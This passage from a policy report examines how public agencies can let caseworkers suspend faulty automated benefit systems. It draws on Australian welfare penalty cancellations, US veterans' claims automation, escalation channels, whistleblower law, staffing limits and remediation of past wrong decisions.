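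Industrial workers with stop-work authority have tended to use it too little, but the United Steelworkers note that there are few studies of such programmes in the United States, so nobody can say how many stops were mistaken. Staff do make mistakes when they override software. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated that 9,900 overrides of the rating software's warnings and calculations in six months of 2024 were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification, and found that they led to unnecessary medical examinations and improper payments (VA OIG, 2026). A mistaken suspension would have held up every veteran's claim, whereas each override affected only one.

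Staff could also stop a system for tactical reasons, such as to slow a programme that threatens their jobs or to gain leverage in a pay dispute. An agency can limit this by requiring a recorded reason and ending each suspension after a day unless a second person confirms it. It should discipline people only for acting in bad faith, because punishing honest mistakes would deter reviewers from raising concerns. The Steelworkers' guide quotes an industry-funded safety centre that advises managers to praise employees who stop work and to avoid second-guessing them.

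Leaving the decision to management has a better-documented drawback, which is that it can delay a suspension. In September 2023, outside lawyers advising Australia's employment department on another matter warned that its software might be unlawfully cancelling welfare payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and didn't pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them at the first warning, but thought the draft gave it enough reason to act immediately.

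The second arrangement avoids most of that delay and leaves the decision with someone who can weigh the effects on the whole agency. In the benefits example, the fault adds 80 wrong decisions a day, so a two-day wait adds 160, while a ten-month wait would add about 17,000. The deadline needs a consequence, however, or the named person can keep the system running by not answering. Toyota's andon cord stops the line if no team leader comes in time. An agency could likewise suspend the disputed part of the system automatically if the deadline passes without an answer.

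### Could staff use the power to halt a lawful policy?

Voters can remove a minister but not a caseworker who blocks a policy that parliament has approved, which is an objection to letting caseworkers suspend a system. The objection is weaker where a fallback exists, because staff can keep applying the policy by hand. Without a fallback, suspending the software also suspends the policy. In September 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations stopped cancelling payments to people who failed to reconnect with employment services, and according to the department, those cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. For 25 months, officials did not apply a penalty that was still in the law. A single caseworker should not be able to cause that, which is another reason to give the decision to a named official who answers to ministers.

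In the same case, though, the software's own operation was inconsistent with what parliament had decided. In 2022 parliament amended the law on cancelling payments for repeated failures, changing "must" to "may", but the software went on cancelling payments as before. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, had asked about the removal of "must" while the bill was still in draft, and described a meeting about its questions as "critically important". The department replied that it did not expect any change to existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia pressed the point.

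In the United States, a 2022 law required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to explain to Congress how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that VA's plan did not fully explain that it was already granting some death benefits without any human involvement. Reviewers who report such gaps strengthen democratic control over automation.

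An agency can respect both concerns by limiting the grounds for a suspension. Staff could suspend the system when it departs from the law, the stated policy or its expected accuracy, or when it causes unintended harm. Disagreement with the policy itself would not be enough.

### A working escalation channel

Suppose a caseworker notices that a model keeps flagging separated parents who share custody, as in the earlier example under the EU AI Act. A working channel would deal with the concern like this:

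1. The caseworker records each wrong flag in a log that all reviewers share, with the type of claim, the right answer and the likely cause.
2. When the entries reach a threshold, or when any reviewer asks, the concern goes to a named duty manager who has the authority and the technical means to suspend the model. A deputy covers absences.
3. The manager has two working days to decide. If the deadline passes, the agency automatically stops using the model for shared-custody claims.
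4. The manager answers in writing, with reasons that all the reviewers can read.
5. A caseworker who disagrees can go to someone outside the manager's chain of command, such as the head of internal audit, who can also order a partial suspension.
6. While staff test the model on old shared-custody claims, caseworkers decide new ones by hand. The model continues to process the rest.
7. Someone who does not own the model decides whether it may resume, after seeing the test results and hearing from the caseworker who found the fault.

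The shared log has the strongest support, because 20 reviewers who pool their results can detect in a day a problem that one reviewer would need weeks to notice. Ordinary quality checks are a poor substitute. The War Horse reports that VA specialists review three to five random claims from each claims rater every month, but this tests the rater more than the software. Services Australia checked whether decisions complied with the law, but it assumed that automated cancellations were lawful. The log must therefore let staff question the rule itself as well as how it is applied.

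Legis1 reports that VA launched a tool for employee feedback almost ten years after auditors found its claims system full of defects. Staff also need time to log errors. If a manager counts only finished claims, a reviewer who stops to describe an error falls behind, so time spent on the log has to count as work.

Two real cases support requiring a named recipient and a deadline. Michigan's nurses took their concerns to a committee that could pause their alert, while Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt reached senior officials who had no duty to test them. The cases differ in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment. The two-day deadline is a judgement, and a system that can injure people within hours would need a shorter one.

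The recommendation to require a written answer is also based mostly on judgement. The Steelworkers' guide gives it some indirect support, since it lists managers' failure to correct hazards that workers had reported before as one reason workers are reluctant to stop a job.

Reporting a concern outside management can get it investigated, but the investigation may be slow. In July 2024, someone used the VA inspector general's hotline to allege that a manager in Philadelphia was letting a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. People outside the manager's control investigated, and VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) appeared 14 months later. That is far too long to leave a faulty model running, so whoever receives concerns from outside the management chain needs the power to order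 a temporary suspension before the investigation is complete.

The main risk in a partial suspension is suspending too little, as Australia's employment department did in 2024. The department had to pause two further groups of penalties in March 2025. It would have been safer to pause every automated penalty that might share the fault, then resume each one as the lawyers cleared it.

### Is it fair to suspend a system midway?

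A suspension can treat similar people differently. Suppose the model flags one separated parent on Monday, the agency suspends the model on Wednesday, and a second parent with identical records files a claim on Thursday. The first parent waits for money while the second gets paid. The agency can correct this by clearing Monday's flag and every other flag with the same cause. Continuing to flag parents for consistency would only harm more people.

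Suspension is harder when the fallback is slower than the system. If caseworkers take three weeks over claims that the model used to approve overnight, the people the suspension is meant to protect may wait longer than everyone else. The agency could pay them provisionally and check their claims later, as long as it decides in advance who bears the loss if a claim turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, parents who were protected from a false flag may later have to repay the money.

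### Who decides on resumption?

A repair can introduce new errors. In the Australian system, the fixes for two earlier software faults created a third, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. This is a good reason to test a repaired system before anyone relies on it.

There is less evidence about who should judge the tests. The director who owned the Dutch tax authority's blacklist had it restored three days after the first shutdown, before anyone had settled whether it was lawful. Owners have an interest in restarting their systems, so it is sensible to let someone else decide, but one case is not enough to tell how much difference this makes.

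Australia left the decisions to suspend and to restart the system with the head of the employment department, though a different person held the post by the time parts of it resumed. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan made the October 2026 restart conditional on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The provisions that need more human judgement were to stay out of use until early 2027. Restarting in stages lets staff find a fault in one part before it affects the others.

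### Legal protection for people who report

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's existing whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this protection began on 2 August 2026 and covers anyone in a professional relationship with a company subject to the Act, if EU law governs the relationship.

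The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion against people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, so a caseworker does not have to be right to be protected. An employer that penalises the caseworker afterwards must prove that it had another reason. Organisations with 50 or more workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and they must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The caseworker may also go straight to a public authority.

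Three months is too long to wait while a system keeps running. In the benefits example, the fault would cause more than 5,000 extra wrong decisions in that time. An agency that relies only on its legal whistleblowing channel could therefore do serious harm even if it meets every deadline.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, and can receive updates and answer questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists suspected breaches of the rules for high-risk systems among the subjects the tool covers. But a national authority would usually supervise a benefits agency, so the AI Office may not be able to act. A separate tool lets anyone, including a claimant, file a complaint under Article 85, though not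 anonymously.

These laws protect people who report a breach, but many harmful errors break no rule. The sepsis alert in Michigan was lawful when it overwhelmed the nurses. The supplier of the custody model could argue that the model met its stated accuracy. The duty to suspend a high-risk system also starts only in December 2027, so until then a caseworker who reports that an agency has failed to suspend its model may not be reporting a breach of the AI Act. The directive does cover data protection law, so it might protect the caseworker if the model also misuses personal data.

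The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 gives US federal employees broader protection in one respect, because it covers reports of gross mismanagement and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as well as breaches of the law. A VA claims examiner could therefore be protected without identifying a broken rule. But the mismanagement must be gross, and the Act generally does not protect disagreement with a lawful policy.

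Whistleblower measures specific to AI have focused on other dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, covered AI-related breaches of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits would not obviously qualify. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but not the staff of an agency that uses an ordinary model.

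Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy found in November 2025 that no federal law explicitly regulated AI in workplaces, and that state bills mainly dealt with decisions about workers, such as hiring and pay. Pennsylvania instead agreed with the union for its social services staff to set up a worker board that oversees generative AI tools. In describing the board, the centre does not mention a power to suspend the tools. Still, a board could raise a concern on behalf of many caseworkers, so that no one person has to take the risk of raising it alone.

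None of these laws requires an organisation to suspend a system because a protected employee asked it to. An employer can partly make up for this by promising the same protection to anyone who reports a suspected error in good faith, whether or not the error breaks a rule.

### Can the organisation afford to stop?

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but only if the software had minimal privileges, the networks were secure and a good risk management framework was in place. Rojas also favoured continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted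 to keep humans involved.

Rojas was speaking about IT and security rather than benefits, and monitoring software can replace some routine reviewing. But the software cannot decide claims while the system is suspended. If an agency has too few staff to check the system's work, it is even further short of the number needed to do that work by hand.

The benefits agency receives 2,000 claims a day, and its 20 reviewers can each decide about ten. If they do nothing else, the agency can suspend the model for up to 10% of claims without building up a backlog. Shared-custody claims make up 4% of the total, which eight reviewers could handle. If the agency cuts its staff to six reviewers, suspending the model for even those claims would make people wait. The cuts raise C, the burden of the fallback in the earlier rule, so the agency needs stronger evidence to suspend the system even though it is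 just as faulty as before.

VA may be close to this position. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Democratic Representative Nikki Budzinski said the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said its automated tools often produced incorrect information and that examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester". FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* also reports the department's reply that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

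Budzinski was criticising a political opponent's administration and relaying what staff had said, but employees have made similar complaints directly. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports employees' view that a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that such a tool was "really hit or miss". Anderson could process more claims with it but often had to find what it had missed.

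Those employees can correct a claim, but suspending the tool would be disruptive. About 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were waiting for evidence, which the tool gathers and summarises. VA had already made overtime compulsory and raised it from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025, so it had few spare staff hours. By contrast, VA had no difficulty indefinitely pausing a planned tool that would have proposed disability ratings, because no claims depended on it yet.

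An agency cannot solve this problem quickly by hiring. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and its accuracy fell from about 97% in early 2022. Some observers blamed the time it took to train the new staff. Auditors had also found gaps in how VA managed that training, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026).

Skills can also fade among the staff who remain. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to take over from an AI system cannot be seen in the system's output and decays when the system works well. In Bauer's model, buyers will not pay for that ability unless a contract certifies it. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the model is theoretical, but the problem is plausible. An agency could test its fallback by having staff decide one type of claim by hand for a day every few months and counting how many they finish and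 how many they get right.

### When a backlog would do more harm

A suspension can harm applicants, as an error can. VA automates some decisions on death benefits for the families of veterans who died from service-related causes. VA's Office of Inspector General examined about 8,100 automated decisions made in a year and found that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency. That rate alone makes the case for a suspension look stronger than it was, because the evidence supported most of the grants and many of the faults were in the explanations that families received. At least 2% of the decisions, or about 160, led to improper payments, which totalled at least $2.7 million.

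Suspending the whole system would have delayed thousands of sound payments to bereaved families. VA could instead have kept the automatic grants, corrected the letters, and asked staff to check eligibility and the medical evidence before payment. The system already sent staff any claim it could not grant, so a fallback existed. VA learned of the preliminary findings in March 2025, yet investigators found similar errors in 20 more decisions from that September and October.

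A smaller backlog does not always mean that applicants are better off. The VA cut its average decision time from about five months to under three. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links the rush to inaccurate decisions, denials and long appeals. A veteran who is wrongly refused after three months and then appeals may wait longer than one who gets the right decision after five months.

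### Repairing past decisions

A suspension protects future applicants, but people the system has already refused stay refused until someone reopens their cases. The agency has to find those people, stop any penalties or debt collection still under way, decide each case again and pay what it owes.

Good records make the affected decisions much easier to find. Suppose the faulty rule in the first example, which affected claims that mention income from abroad, ran for 12 weeks. The agency made 120,000 decisions in that time, including 18,000 on such claims. If its records show which ones, 20 reviewers can recheck them in 90 working days. If not, they have to recheck all 120,000, which takes 600 working days. Even with good records, each week of delay before the suspension adds seven and a half working days of rechecking.

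The agency may also have deleted the records. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, but Australia's unlawful cancellations went on for more than two years. An agency that keeps logs only for the required six months could lose the evidence it needs to find the earliest victims.

The first count of those affected is often too low. Australia's employment department initially identified 964 people with unlawful cancellations. In March 2025 ACOSS, the national umbrella body for welfare organisations, reported that further failures across the penalty system had affected more than 10,000. A reviewer's concern may reveal only part of a wider fault, so the agency should also look for other decisions that used the same data or rule.

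One wrong decision can distort later ones. Under the Australian scheme, a first penalty costs a job seeker one week's payment, a second costs two, and a third cancels the payment. If a wrong first penalty led to a harsher one later, staff have to refund the first and work through the sequence again as if it had never happened.

The agency should bear most of the burden of proof, because it made the error and holds most of the data. Shepparton News reported that many people in Australia instead had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggested considering large-scale remedies as well as case-by-case ones. Its second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examines how the agencies were correcting the cancellations.

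DEWR now uses its own data to identify people who are likely to qualify for compensation, and began inviting them to claim in October 2026, 27 months after the first pause. Inviting people is better than waiting for them to discover the scheme, but they still have to apply. An agency that knows the amount of a missed payment could pay it without requiring a claim. Other losses, such as eviction or a high-interest loan, do not appear in its records, so it has to ask people about them.
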